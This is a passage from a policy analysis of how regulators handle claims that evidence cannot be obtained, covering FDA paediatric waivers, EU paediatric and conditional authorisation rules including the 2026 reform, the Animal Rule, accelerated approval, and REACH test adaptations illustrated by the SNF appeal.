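The largest number, 1,669, counts the waivers that the drug centre granted on the ground that a study was impossible or too hard. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the FDA generally uses this ground for diseases that children rarely or never have. The agency keeps a list of these diseases, and breast cancer is one of the conditions for which it routinely waives studies. A company cannot recruit children with a disease that no child has. But the better reason for not demanding the study is much closer to inappropriateness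 than to impossibility, since no doctor needs to know how to treat a child for that disease.

If the disease is rare in children but does occur, a study's results would matter to the few who have it, but it is hard to find enough of them to study. The FDA's total combines these cases with those where there are no patients at all, so it doesn't show how often companies avoid a study that would have been informative. Someone could begin to separate the two kinds of case by matching each waiver in the agency's published table to its disease.

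### Stricter proof for a failed formulation

A company that seeks a waiver because it cannot make a suitable formulation for children faces a more demanding test. It must document why it cannot, including a detailed account of what it tried. The FDA thinks this ground should generally apply only where "unusually difficult technological problems" prevented the company from making the formulation, and may ask outside experts for advice. If the agency grants the waiver, it publishes the company's submission, which competitors can read. The waiver covers only the age groups that needed the formulation.

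A company claiming that studies are impossible or highly impracticable must also justify its request in writing and supply evidence. But the guide does not require it to describe any failed attempts, and the rule about publishing the company's submission does not apply.

This is partly reasonable, since nobody should have to document attempts to recruit children with a disease that only adults get. It is less reasonable when patients exist but the company says it could not find enough of them. The FDA asks for more when a company wants to extend a deferral because recruitment is slow. The company should report how common the condition is, where patients live, how many clinical sites it contacted, and how many patients it screened and enrolled. The same information would help a reviewer judge a request for a waiver on the ground that studies are impracticable.

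The gap between 1,669 waivers and eight isn't enough to conclude that strict proof drives companies to the broader ground, because other explanations also fit the counts. Failed formulations can justify only partial waivers, adult-only diseases are common, and a company still working on a formulation can ask for a deferral. It may also be that most companies that try to make a children's version succeed.

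### How often the FDA got it wrong

Between August 2008 and April 2009, FDA staff checked whether their colleagues had applied the law correctly. FDA's *Retrospective Review of Information Submitted and Actions Taken in Response to PREA* covers drugs approved between January 2004 and September 2007. The staff sampled roughly every fifth application from the drug centre and every second from the biologics centre, and examined 87 waivers.

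The reviewers judged 59 of these waivers (68%) to be correct. In 19 cases (22%) the FDA had accepted a reason that the law did not allow, and in another nine (10%) it had accepted a reason that the law allowed but that did not apply to the product. Nearly a third of the waivers were therefore wrong as granted, although the reviewers thought some might have qualified on another ground.

The most common invalid reason was that companies had already studied similar products in children. The FDA's form listed this as an option, which came from an earlier set of rules that a court suspended in 2002. The agency had not updated the form when Congress passed PREA, so some officials probably chose the reason just because it was listed.

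Other invalid reasons were grounds for a deferral rather than a waiver. One was that the adult studies were ready for approval, which justifies postponing the children's studies but not cancelling them. Sometimes the FDA recorded no reason.

In two cases the FDA had waived studies because the existing formulation did not suit children, without any evidence that the company had tried to make one that did. The law requires companies to make a suitable formulation, so the FDA had treated required work as impossible when it had not been attempted. None of the waivers in the sample used the formulation ground properly.

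These findings concern the regulator's mistakes. The review does not report what the companies asked for, so it can't show how often they interpreted a ground for waiver too broadly. It may also have missed some errors, because medical officers did not re-examine a waiver if it cited a permitted ground and the FDA routinely waived studies for that disease, unless something else raised a question.

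Deferrals did much better, with 42 of 43 judged consistent with the law. But the test was easier, because reviewers generally accepted a deferral if the approval letter contained the standard wording requiring later studies. In a few cases, it was still unclear to them why the company had not started earlier.

Congress created the Pediatric Review Committee in 2007, and the FDA has since corrected the form and trained its staff. All the waivers in the sample predate the committee, so the error rate is evidence that such a check was needed but does not show how well the committee works.

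### Warnings on the label

If the FDA waives studies because a drug appears unsafe for children, PREA requires the label to describe the danger. This discourages companies from exaggerating a danger to avoid the cost of a trial, because doctors would then read about it on the drug's label.

Compliance seems to be good. From December 2003 to August 2020 the FDA issued 116 safety waivers for 84 drugs and biological products, and the labels described the safety issue for 106 of those waivers (91%). They did so for 33 of the 38 waivers issued from 2008 to 2011, and for 39 of the 40 issued from 2016 onwards.

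The early record looks incomplete. The count includes only one safety waiver from before 2008, but the FDA's much smaller sample from those years includes about nine. The evidence for a high rate of compliance is therefore stronger for the later period.

PREA's label requirement for safety waivers is of no use when a company says it cannot find enough patients. The label could still state that nobody has studied the drug in children and explain why, which would at least let a doctor tell a known danger from a gap in the evidence.

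### Europe's three grounds

The EU's Paediatric Regulation of 2006 imposes a similar duty. Unless it obtains a waiver, a company must agree a paediatric investigation plan with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), setting out which studies it will do and when. Article 11 allows a waiver on three grounds: the medicine is likely to be ineffective or unsafe in children, the disease occurs only in adults, or the medicine offers no significant benefit over existing treatments for children.

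Article 11 has a separate waiver ground for diseases that occur only in adults. The FDA instead classes studies of these diseases in children as impossible or impracticable. Article 11 has no general waiver ground for studies that are impossible, impracticable or expensive.

The European rules address difficulty in Article 22. Once a company and the EMA have agreed a plan, the company can propose changes or ask for a deferral or a waiver if it meets difficulties that make the plan unworkable or no longer appropriate. By that stage it should have evidence to show the reviewers, such as a trial that opened and failed to recruit. An American company, by contrast, can obtain a waiver by predicting that a study will be impracticable.

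The 2006 regulation is being replaced. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to the new regulation on 25 November 2026. The replacement, Regulation 2026/2648, enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028.

The details and article numbers below come from the compromise text of February 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). In a March presentation, *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), the European Commission's health department, DG SANTE, described the content as final but warned that legal references might still change.

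Article 84 of that text takes over the rule on unworkable plans and requires any waiver requested at this stage to be "in accordance with Article 75", which contains the ordinary grounds for a waiver. A company can therefore ask to change a plan because it is difficult to carry out, but difficulty by itself does not justify a waiver. If a trial has failed to recruit enough participants, the company must normally redesign the study or ask for more time.

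The EMA also considers difficulty to some extent before it agrees to a plan, because it must consider whether the expected benefits justify the proposed studies. A company that expects trouble finding patients can argue for a smaller study. This seems better than requiring either a full trial or none, but it makes concessions harder to count, because a plan with a smaller study does not appear in the statistics as an exemption.

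### Class waivers

Most waivers apply to one product. In Europe, a class waiver covers a whole group of medicines, such as all those for a disease that only adults get. This is a sensible way to handle repeated identical requests, in the spirit of ACUS's advice. In the United States, a company with a drug for an adult-only disease can consult the FDA's list, but it still has to submit a study plan and obtain its own waiver.

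Class waivers are available if the medicines are likely to be ineffective or unsafe in children, or if the disease occurs only in adults. Under the Council's text, a lack of benefit over existing treatments can justify a waiver only for a specific medicine, not for a class.

The weakness of a class waiver is that it covers medicines nobody has yet examined, including ones that work in a new way. The EMA may need to withdraw it if doctors begin to find the disease in children, or if a new drug for the adult disease turns out to act on something that matters in a childhood disease. The EMA can review a waiver at any time. If it revokes one, companies have 36 months before the duty to provide paediatric data applies. This delay protects companies that planned their trials around the waiver, but it also means medicines can reach the market in the meantime without any studies in children.

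### What the 2026 reform changes

The main change to the grounds for a waiver concerns how a medicine works. Under the 2006 rules, a company can obtain a waiver because the adult disease it has chosen to treat does not occur in children, even if the drug might help children with another disease. The FDA's review described this problem in American law. A drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia in adults might also act against neuroblastoma, a cancer of young children, but the agency could not require a study because the company had applied only for leukaemia.

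Congress changed the American rule for cancer in 2017. Since August 2020, a company applying to sell a new drug for an adult cancer has had to investigate it in children if the FDA finds that the drug's molecular target is substantially relevant to a childhood cancer. This applies even to drugs for rare diseases. The FDA reports early evidence that companies are considering and starting studies that the law did not require before.

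The EU reform adopts the same idea without limiting it to cancer. The EU currently grants waivers on the basis of the adult disease alone (Clinical Leader, 2026). Under the new Article 75, a company will not be able to obtain a waiver on the ground that the disease occurs only in adults if existing scientific data show that the medicine's mechanism of action is relevant to a different childhood disease "in the same therapeutic area". The same restriction applies to waivers for medicines that offer no significant benefit over existing treatments, but not to waivers for medicines that are likely to be unsafe or ineffective in children.

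Looking at the mechanism gives the regulator a basis for asking about uses that the company has left out. Without it, there would be a gap similar to the one in Team-NB's example of the pain-relief stimulator, except that here the company would limit what the regulator considers by choosing which adult disease to name.

The new test will lead to disputes. A drug may not work in two diseases just because they share a molecular target, and a company may have to run a trial for a use it never intended to sell. Much depends on how closely related two diseases must be to belong to the same therapeutic area, and on how much data is needed to show that a mechanism is "relevant". The EMA must publish guidelines, and the Commission can amend the grounds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, so the grounds may change without another full reform.

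Several provisions make waivers easier to examine. The EMA must keep a public list of waivers, publish its decisions and the scientific conclusions behind them, and report each year how many waivers it granted, with a summary of the reasons. Each medicine's official product information must record any waiver, whatever its ground. This goes further than the American label rule for safety waivers.

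The reform also limits how long deferrals can last. The EMA can grant one for up to five years and extend it by no more than the original period. If an extension takes the total beyond five years, the EMA must publish detailed reasons. It must also name companies that fail to meet their paediatric obligations.

EPTRI campaigned for stronger criteria on mechanism of action and considers them an achievement, but it worries that the EMA may not keep dedicated, permanent expertise in children's medicines. Under the new rules, the EMA will normally consult its general committee on human medicines about waivers, and that committee must bring in specialists when necessary. The committee can also define situations in which the EMA need not consult it. Deciding whether an adult drug's mechanism matters in a childhood disease takes more specialised knowledge than checking whether children get the adult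 disease, so the new test will rely heavily on the expertise that EPTRI fears the EMA may lose.

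## Medicines approved without full evidence: stating the inability and accepting conditions

A paediatric waiver excuses a company from studying one group of patients. European and American law also let companies sell some medicines without full evidence for any patients, if they admit what is missing and accept conditions in return. These companies argue that nobody can run the missing trials, or that patients shouldn't have to wait for the results, rather than that the trials would be uninformative.

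### Exceptional circumstances in the EU

The EU normally refuses a medicine if the company has not sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy. Regulation 726/2004, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2022), makes an exception in Article 14(8). A company can obtain an authorisation under exceptional circumstances if it shows that it cannot provide comprehensive data on the medicine's efficacy and safety under normal conditions of use. It must have "objective, verifiable reasons", and these must fall under one of three grounds in Annex I to the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001):

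- Rarity: the disease is so rare that the company "cannot reasonably be expected" to provide comprehensive evidence.
- The state of science: nobody can provide comprehensive information with present scientific knowledge.
- Medical ethics: collecting the information would breach generally accepted ethical principles.

The scientific and ethical grounds cover evidence that can't be collected at all or can't be collected ethically. The rarity ground is partly about difficulty, because a company with unlimited time and money might eventually find enough patients. But the annex accepts only difficulty caused by a shortage of patients, so a company can't qualify by showing that a trial in a common disease would be slow or expensive. A reviewer can also check how many people have a disease without relying on the company's accounts. The American ground for paediatric waivers, "highly impracticable",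 isn't limited to a shortage of patients.

"Reasonably" is still open to interpretation, because the annex does not set a number of patients. A large trial is impossible for a disease with 40 known patients in Europe, but it might be possible for one with 4,000 if hospitals in several countries cooperated.

The authorities can require a company that qualifies to complete a programme of studies by a deadline, and can then reassess the medicine's benefits and risks. They can restrict the medicine to prescription or hospital use. They can also make the company warn doctors, in the package leaflet, that the information on the medicine is "as yet inadequate in certain specified respects". The EMA publishes its assessment and its reasons for recommending approval, with commercial secrets removed, so outsiders can see why it accepted the company's claim.

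The authorisation continues only if it passes an annual reassessment of "these conditions". This most naturally means that the authorities review the conditions they attached, such as reporting safety incidents. Article 14(8) does not separately require anyone to check whether the company is still unable to get the data. That check matters most when the inability is due to the state of science, since a new way of measuring a disease could make a study possible a few years after approval.

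### Conditional authorisation, where the data should come later

Article 14-a of the same regulation covers medicines whose makers can probably supply the missing data but have not done so yet. It defers the requirement for those data only if the authorities judge that patients gain more from having the medicine now than they risk from the gaps in the evidence.

| | Exceptional circumstances | Conditional authorisation |
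|---|---|---|
| What the company must show about the missing data | It is unable to provide them | It is likely to be able to provide them |
| Which medicines qualify | Those that meet one of the three grounds | Those for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, where patients have an unmet medical need |
| How long it lasts | Five years, subject to annual reassessment | One year, renewable |
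| How it becomes an ordinary authorisation | Article 14(8) sets out no procedure | The company fulfils its obligations and the EMA gives a favourable opinion |

A company cannot honestly make both claims about the same data. A company that wanted to avoid a trial would prefer to say it could not run one, because a conditional authorisation commits it to completing studies. The demand for verifiable reasons therefore matters most when the company chooses its route.

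The EU granted 89 conditional authorisations from 2006 to the end of 2023, 42 of them in the last four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, which covers medicines approved between 2011 and 2023, found that companies had typically tested medicines on fewer patients before an exceptional-circumstances approval than before a conditional one. This would be expected if companies mostly use the exceptional route for very rare diseases, but it doesn't show whether larger trials were possible.

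### The Animal Rule

Some drugs treat injuries that researchers may not inflict on people to test a treatment. FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals* explains that the agency has had special rules since July 2002 for products against lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. Under these rules, known as the Animal Rule, a company can use animal experiments to show that such a product works, but it must still meet the ordinary safety requirements, which include testing in people.

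A company can use the rule only if efficacy trials in people would be unethical because they would deliberately expose healthy volunteers to the substance. Field trials, which would study the product after an accident or an attack, must also not have been feasible. FDA's *§ 314.600 Scope* excludes products that could be approved under the agency's other standards for efficacy.

"Feasible" has a narrower meaning here than in the disputes over cotton dust and cadmium. Collecting the evidence isn't feasible because poisonings and attacks are rare and unpredictable, and a company can't create that obstacle by setting a small research budget.

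The FDA applied the rule when it approved raxibacumab, an antibody for inhalational anthrax, in December 2012. The disease often kills even treated patients, so researchers could not infect volunteers, and too few people catch it for a field trial. The developer therefore had to meet the four conditions for animal evidence in the FDA's *Approval of New Drugs When Human Efficacy Studies Are Not Ethical* (2002).

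1. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it. Raxibacumab binds to a protein that anthrax toxins need to enter cells.
2. The product must normally work in more than one species whose response should predict the human one. The developer used rabbits and monkeys.
3. The result in animals must relate clearly to the benefit that doctors want in people, which usually means survival. At the dose later chosen for adults, 64% of the monkeys and 44% of the rabbits in one study survived. All the animals on a placebo died.
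4. Data on how the drug behaves in animals and people must allow the company to choose an effective human dose. The developer compared levels of the antibody in the blood of animals and healthy volunteers.

The developer also tested the drug's safety in 326 healthy people. It was harder to establish whether the antibody helps patients who would receive antibiotics anyway. In another rabbit study, 82% of the animals survived with both treatments and 65% with antibiotics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without a human trial, the FDA had to accept more doubt than usual about the size of the benefit.

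A company that uses the rule must study its product in people if an emergency ever makes that feasible and ethical. It must also tell patients that the evidence of efficacy comes only from animals. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the later study fails to confirm a benefit, or if the company doesn't pursue the study diligently. But the study depends on an emergency such as an anthrax attack, so it has no set date and may never happen. In practice, the quality of the animal evidence before approval is the safeguard that matters.

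### Whether companies supply the later evidence

The American counterpart to conditional authorisation is accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company can win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can be measured long before anyone can tell whether patients live longer. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients actually benefit. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, the FDA applies its usual standard of evidence but accepts uncertainty about whether the surrogate predicts that benefit.

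*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares how companies met their clinical follow-up duties in Europe and the United States. The table shows the status of those duties in December 2018, after a median of about seven years. It counts approved uses of cancer drugs, including some with regular approvals.

| Clinical follow-up duties | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| All met on time | 1 | 5 |
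| All met, but late | 5 | 8 |
| Some still open, on schedule | 0 | 2 |
| Some still open, behind schedule | 6 | 2 |

The American record looks better partly because of how the FDA counts. In five cases it released the manufacturer from a duty and treated the duty as fulfilled on time. A release can be sensible, for instance if another trial has answered the question, but it's an exemption and produces no evidence, so counting it as a study delivered on time overstates compliance.

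Studies required under conditional or accelerated approvals were less overdue than those required under regular ones. In Europe, the median delay was six months for conditional approvals and 29 months for regular ones. In the United States, it was zero for accelerated approvals and 17.5 months for regular ones. This fits the idea that companies work faster when their approval is provisional, but the samples were small, and the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

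Other reviews also found many delays. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* cites work by Banzi and colleagues that found delays or discrepancies in over a third of the EU's conditional approvals. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials, about a third of which had a trial past its original planned completion date.

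These counts depend on the deadlines regulators set. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) also measured delay against the FDA's deadlines. A company with a long deadline can meet it and still leave doctors without an answer for years. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete its confirmatory trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, as *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the trial, which therefore never produced the evidence.

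### The 2022 law and automatic expiry

Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and the company is already earning money from the drug. In December 2022, Congress responded to delays in confirmatory trials by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the time of approval, the FDA must specify the conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and milestones. Companies must report their progress about every six months. The act also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

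The FDA first completed that procedure for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma (blood cancer) drug whose confirmatory trial had failed to show a benefit. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made it final in February 2024. Under the old procedure, the agency took about two and a half years from its first proposal to remove Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth.

Two cases are too few to establish how much faster withdrawals have become, and Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling it in the United States. Faster withdrawal also doesn't show that trials now finish on time. The studies described above cover approvals from before the act, and many trials that began under it will take years to produce results.

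Regulators can find it difficult to withdraw a medicine even when the evidence for it is poor. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation* gives the example of midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. American regulators struggled to remove it because doctors, professional organisations and patients objected. In Japan, by contrast, conditional approvals for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells, expire automatically if the company does not obtain a standard approval within the time allowed.

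Automatic expiry is a form of adverse default, since the company loses its approval if the evidence doesn't arrive, without the regulator having to prove that the product fails. But patients could lose a treatment that works because its manufacturer ran a trial badly or ran out of money. The EU's conditional authorisations also expire after a year, though Article 14-a puts no limit on renewals.

The EU's 2026 reform, which EPTRI reports was published in the Official Journal on 3 December, will replace both the 2004 regulation and the 2001 directive. Under the February compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), the EMA's committee can recommend requiring a company to substantiate a medicine's clinical benefit when the link between a surrogate endpoint and patients' health is substantially uncertain. The committee can also consider evidence that the company did not submit. This could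 help it test a company's claim that it cannot provide full evidence, for example if a competitor had recruited patients with the same disease.

### The plausible mechanism route

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, a baby with a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. They used a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. The therapy was made for one child, so nobody could have compared a treated group with an untreated one.

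That November, the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its biologics centre, described a "plausible mechanism" route for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a company must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly linked to the disease, and develop a therapy that acts directly on the cause. Makary and Prasad also expected the company to know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the therapy reached its target, and show that patients improved. Companies would keep collecting data on safety and lasting benefit after approval.

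The known course of the untreated disease replaces a control group. This works well when the disease is predictable and the effect is large. If every untreated child with a particular mutation dies in infancy and several treated children reach school age, a randomised trial would add little. It works badly when patients vary widely or sometimes improve without treatment, because a few good results could be luck.

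McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* reports that the FDA does not regard this as a new approval pathway and that companies must still meet existing legal standards. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) states that the draft is non-binding. The guidance therefore changes what can count as sufficient evidence but leaves the formal requirement in place.

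The case for the route is strong when a disease affects only a handful of people. If regulators insisted on randomised trials, they could not approve any treatment for these patients, however well it worked. Doctors would then need permission and funding for another experiment each time they wanted to treat a new patient. The route also lets developers apply what they learn from one therapy to another. For example, two gene-editing therapies may differ only in the short piece of RNA that guides the editor to the right place.

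### How far "not feasible" could spread

Critics worry that companies will claim randomisation is infeasible in diseases where a trial is possible but slow or expensive. The wording gives some reason for this concern. McDermott describes the framework as for treatments whose unique nature makes traditional randomised trials "potentially infeasible", which is much easier to show than that a trial is impossible. The original article also left the route open to some common diseases without good treatments. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the draft left significant questions open for companies and investors.

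Later guidance makes the boundary between inappropriate evidence and hard-to-get evidence more important. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* describes an approach that would allow several variants of a product to begin human testing under one application. Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (2026) reports a plan for approving therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease.

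Grouping variants is efficient, but it weakens the argument that there are too few patients for a trial. A disease may affect 500 people even if each mutation affects only five. If the variants are similar enough for evidence about one to support another, they may be similar enough to study in a single trial, perhaps by randomly assigning patients to immediate or delayed treatment. Delay would be unethical if the disease kills quickly or causes irreversible damage. Otherwise, a company that groups variants for approval should have to explain why it can't study them together in a trial.

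Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack a working version of a muscle protein. The therapy makes their muscles produce a shortened form of the protein. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2023 on evidence that patients' muscles were producing it. A placebo-controlled trial in 125 boys then missed its main goal, a better score on a test of movement. Some secondary measures favoured the treatment, and the FDA broadened the approval in 2024. The trial was feasible even though the disease is rare, and it raised doubts about the therapy's benefit that measuring the protein alone could not have raised.

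## Chemicals in Europe: separate grounds for omitting a test, checked afterwards

Drug regulators review a company's case for omitting evidence before the drug goes on sale. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a firm instead decides for itself that a test is unnecessary or impossible, records this in its file and carries on selling the chemical. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) may examine the claim years later or not at all.

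REACH dates from 2006 and applies to any firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year. The firm must register the chemical by sending ECHA a dossier on its properties. Annexes VII to X of the regulation list the required tests, which increase in number at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. From 100 tonnes, they include a 90-day toxicity study in rodents, a study of harm to unborn animals and a test of how the chemical breaks down in surface water.

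REACH uses the word "adaptation" both for omitting a standard test and for replacing it with other evidence. Annex XI, *General Rules for Adaptation of the Standard Testing Regime* (2006), sets the rules for adaptations, which ECHA "may assess" when it evaluates a dossier. ECHA reviews some tests before firms run them, and National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that it examined 161 testing proposals in 2024. A firm can therefore face more scrutiny in advance for proposing a study than for omitting one.

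### The grounds in Annex XI

Annex XI allows a firm to omit a test if it is scientifically unnecessary or technically impossible, or if people and the environment are hardly exposed to the chemical. The conditions below come from the version the UK kept when it left the EU, as it stood in June 2024. reachonline.eu's *Annex XI* gives the same three headings for the EU.

A firm that calls a test scientifically unnecessary must show that other evidence already answers the question. The annex accepts several kinds:

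- Existing studies that did not follow the standard method, if they cover its key measurements and exposed the animals for a comparable time or longer.
- Several independent sources that together support a conclusion, though none would be enough alone. The annex calls this weight of evidence.
- Predictions from a computer model based on the chemical's structure, if the model is valid and suits that type of chemical.
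- Laboratory tests on cells or tissue.
- Results for a similar chemical, from which the firm predicts the properties of its own. Toxicologists call this read-across.

A firm using this ground must always supply substitute evidence, and for most of these sources the result must be good enough to classify and label the chemical or assess its risks. The standard test would measure something important, unlike a patient trial of the tissue refrigerator, but the firm argues that the answer is already known.

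Under the annex, a firm may be able to use the result of a laboratory test on cells if it indicates that a chemical is dangerous. If the result indicates no danger, the firm must normally run the standard test as well, unless a validation study has established that the laboratory method is scientifically sound. This precaution is sensible because a firm has more reason to accept a reassuring result from a weak test than an alarming one.

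The second ground, technical impossibility, must result from the properties of the substance. The annex's examples include a chemical that is too volatile or unstable to test and one that might explode when mixed with water. A firm can't use this ground just because its laboratory is fully booked or it can't afford the study. As with the American rule on drugs for anthrax, the obstacle must be independent of the company.

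Oddly, Annex XI is least explicit about the duty to explain when a firm omits a test because it is impossible. It repeatedly requires adequate documentation for the other two grounds, but its short section on impossibility requires only that firms respect the limitations stated in the official test methods.

### Proving that nobody is exposed

The third ground applies to many of the more demanding tests. If nobody comes into contact with a chemical, testing whether it harms unborn animals may not change how anyone should handle it. This is one way a test can be inappropriate, but the firm must prove it with a "thorough and rigorous exposure assessment" that meets one of three sets of conditions.

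Under the first set, the firm must show that exposure is absent or insignificant in every use it has identified, across the chemical's whole life. It must also use existing toxicity data to calculate a level of exposure at which it expects no harm, allowing for the extra uncertainty caused by the missing study. It must then show that exposure always stays well below that level.

A footnote bars firms from basing that calculation on a much weaker study. They can't use a safe level from a 28-day study to skip the 90-day study, or a safe level from a screening test for reproductive harm to skip the full study of harm to unborn animals.

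The other two sets of conditions concern containment. Under one, a firm must show that it and its customers keep the chemical under strictly controlled conditions throughout its life. The other applies to a chemical embedded in a finished article. The firm must show that none of the chemical escapes, that exposure is negligible, and that workers handle the chemical under strict controls during manufacture and when it becomes waste. Whichever set the firm relies on, it must pass the conditions of use down the supply chain.

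### Rules for individual tests, and the place of cost

Annexes VII to X also contain their own exemptions. The first column of each annex lists the standard tests, and the second gives specific reasons for omitting or changing each one. For example, a firm can omit the surface-water test if its chemical barely dissolves in water. It can omit a laboratory test for chromosome damage if it already has adequate results from a test in live animals.

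These rules leave less room for argument than wording like "not deemed appropriate" because they depend on facts that a reviewer can look up. For example, ECHA's guidance suggests that the surface-water test may be impossible when a substance's solubility is below about one microgram per litre. But someone has to write such a rule for every test and anticipate when it should apply.

None of the three grounds in Annex XI mentions cost, time or trouble. REACH takes cost into account elsewhere, most obviously in the tonnage bands, where a firm that sells little of a chemical has to provide fewer tests. It also requires firms that register the same chemical to share data from tests on vertebrate animals and to try to agree on how to divide the cost. A small importer may therefore be able to pay for part of an existing study instead of commissioning a new one.

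### How a compliance check works

ECHA examines dossiers through a procedure called a compliance check. Andrew Fasey and Luca Bolzonello (2020) describe its stages in an article on the decisions of ECHA's Board of Appeal, and the Board's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021), which concerns the French company SNF, also describes them.

1. ECHA opens a check and compares the dossier with the list of required tests. If a test is missing, it considers whether the firm has a valid adaptation.
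2. If it finds a data gap, ECHA sends the firm a draft decision, and the firm can comment.
3. The draft goes to the national authorities, which can propose changes and must agree unanimously.
4. ECHA adopts the decision and sets a deadline for the missing information.
5. The firm can run the test, buy access to someone else's study or submit a new adaptation. It can also appeal, which suspends the decision.
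6. ECHA assesses what the firm has sent. If the gap remains, national authorities can impose penalties.

ECHA opened its check on SNF in January 2019, sent the draft in May and adopted the decision in February 2020. After the appeal, SNF had until January 2022, three years after the check began, to supply two of the missing studies.

Firms have the right to answer a decision with another adaptation, which is useful if they have found better evidence. They can also use this right to delay, by slightly improving a weak argument and submitting it again. Fasey and Bolzonello think the threat of penalties should prevent this, provided that national authorities impose them.

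A firm cannot defend itself by arguing that a test is out of proportion to its benefits. Most REACH requirements state exactly what information a firm must provide. Fasey and Bolzonello report the Board's position that once ECHA finds that a firm has not met such a requirement, the agency has no discretion. A firm that calls the request disproportionate is therefore challenging the legislation itself, and the Board won't hear that argument in an appeal about one dossier.

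Some requirements for more advanced studies are open-ended, such as those that require a further study "if necessary". For these, ECHA must show that the test is proportionate and that testing on vertebrate animals is a last resort. The firm can dispute both points.

This approach prevents every compliance check from becoming a negotiation about money. But, as with the EU's device regulation, it gives a firm with a good argument about cost a reason to present it as a different kind of argument.

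### SNF and the claim of zero exposure

SNF imported polymers, which are long molecules built from smaller ones called monomers. REACH does not require firms to register polymers, but an importer may have to register the monomers in them. SNF registered one monomer, cyanoguanidine, in the 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year band, and filed its data separately from the other firms that had registered it.

SNF omitted the study of harm to unborn animals, arguing that exposure "is zero" because it imported the monomer only as part of finished polymers. ECHA objected that some of the monomer might remain unreacted in the polymer, and that more could escape as the polymer broke down. SNF replied that, legally, the monomer's life cycle ended when it became part of a different substance.

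The ECHA Board of Appeal agreed with SNF that an ordinary registration did not have to cover exposure to the monomer after it had become part of a polymer, and found some of ECHA's reasoning wrong. SNF still lost because it was asking for an exemption, which the Board interprets strictly, and this exemption requires evidence about exposure at every stage. SNF had supplied a legal argument about when a substance ceases to exist, but no assessment of whether anyone came into contact with the monomer.

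The ruling means that a firm may have to provide more information to claim an exemption than to run the test. That seems right when the claim is about exposure, because SNF's definition of the chemical's life cycle would have excluded the two routes by which people might be exposed to it, much as the narrow description of the TENS device left out pain relief.

### SNF and the claim of impossibility

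SNF also omitted the surface-water test, claiming that it was not technically feasible because cyanoguanidine is inorganic. Both sides accepted that nobody can test an inorganic substance for biodegradation, so the claim depended entirely on whether cyanoguanidine is organic. ECHA stated in its decision that "The Substance is organic", but gave no reasons.

During the appeal, ECHA called this common chemistry knowledge and pointed out that every other firm registering the chemical had described it as organic. The Board held that these explanations came too late, because ECHA should have given its reasons in the draft, when SNF could still have responded. The Board annulled this part of the decision and sent it back to ECHA, without finding that the substance was inorganic or that the test was impossible.

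A regulator can therefore lose a case even when it may well be right about the science. The duty to give reasons protects firms from careless refusals, but it also requires the agency to write a proper rebuttal even when a firm makes its claim in one sentence. Explicitly requiring firms to justify a claim that a test is impossible would divide that work more fairly.

SNF's third claim concerned the 90-day toxicity study. The company instead cited a German document on workplace exposure limits, which summarised a Japanese rat study from 1991. ECHA found that the information submitted did not establish how many animals were in each group, whether there was a control group, or what the researchers had found in several required examinations. SNF argued that ECHA should have consulted the full document, which was public. The Board replied that the company was responsible for putting the relevant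 evidence in the dossier.

ECHA had an advantage over most reviewers of exemptions, because another firm had already submitted relevant data for all three tests. These data undermined any suggestion that the tests could not be done. SNF could also fill the two gaps in animal data without new experiments, by negotiating access to the existing studies. Accepting its claims would therefore have saved SNF money and trouble but might not have spared any animals.

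### What German researchers found in the dossiers

In a series of studies for Germany's environment agency, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment tried to find out how common weak claims are. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) covered chemicals registered at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, and *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) covered those registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes.

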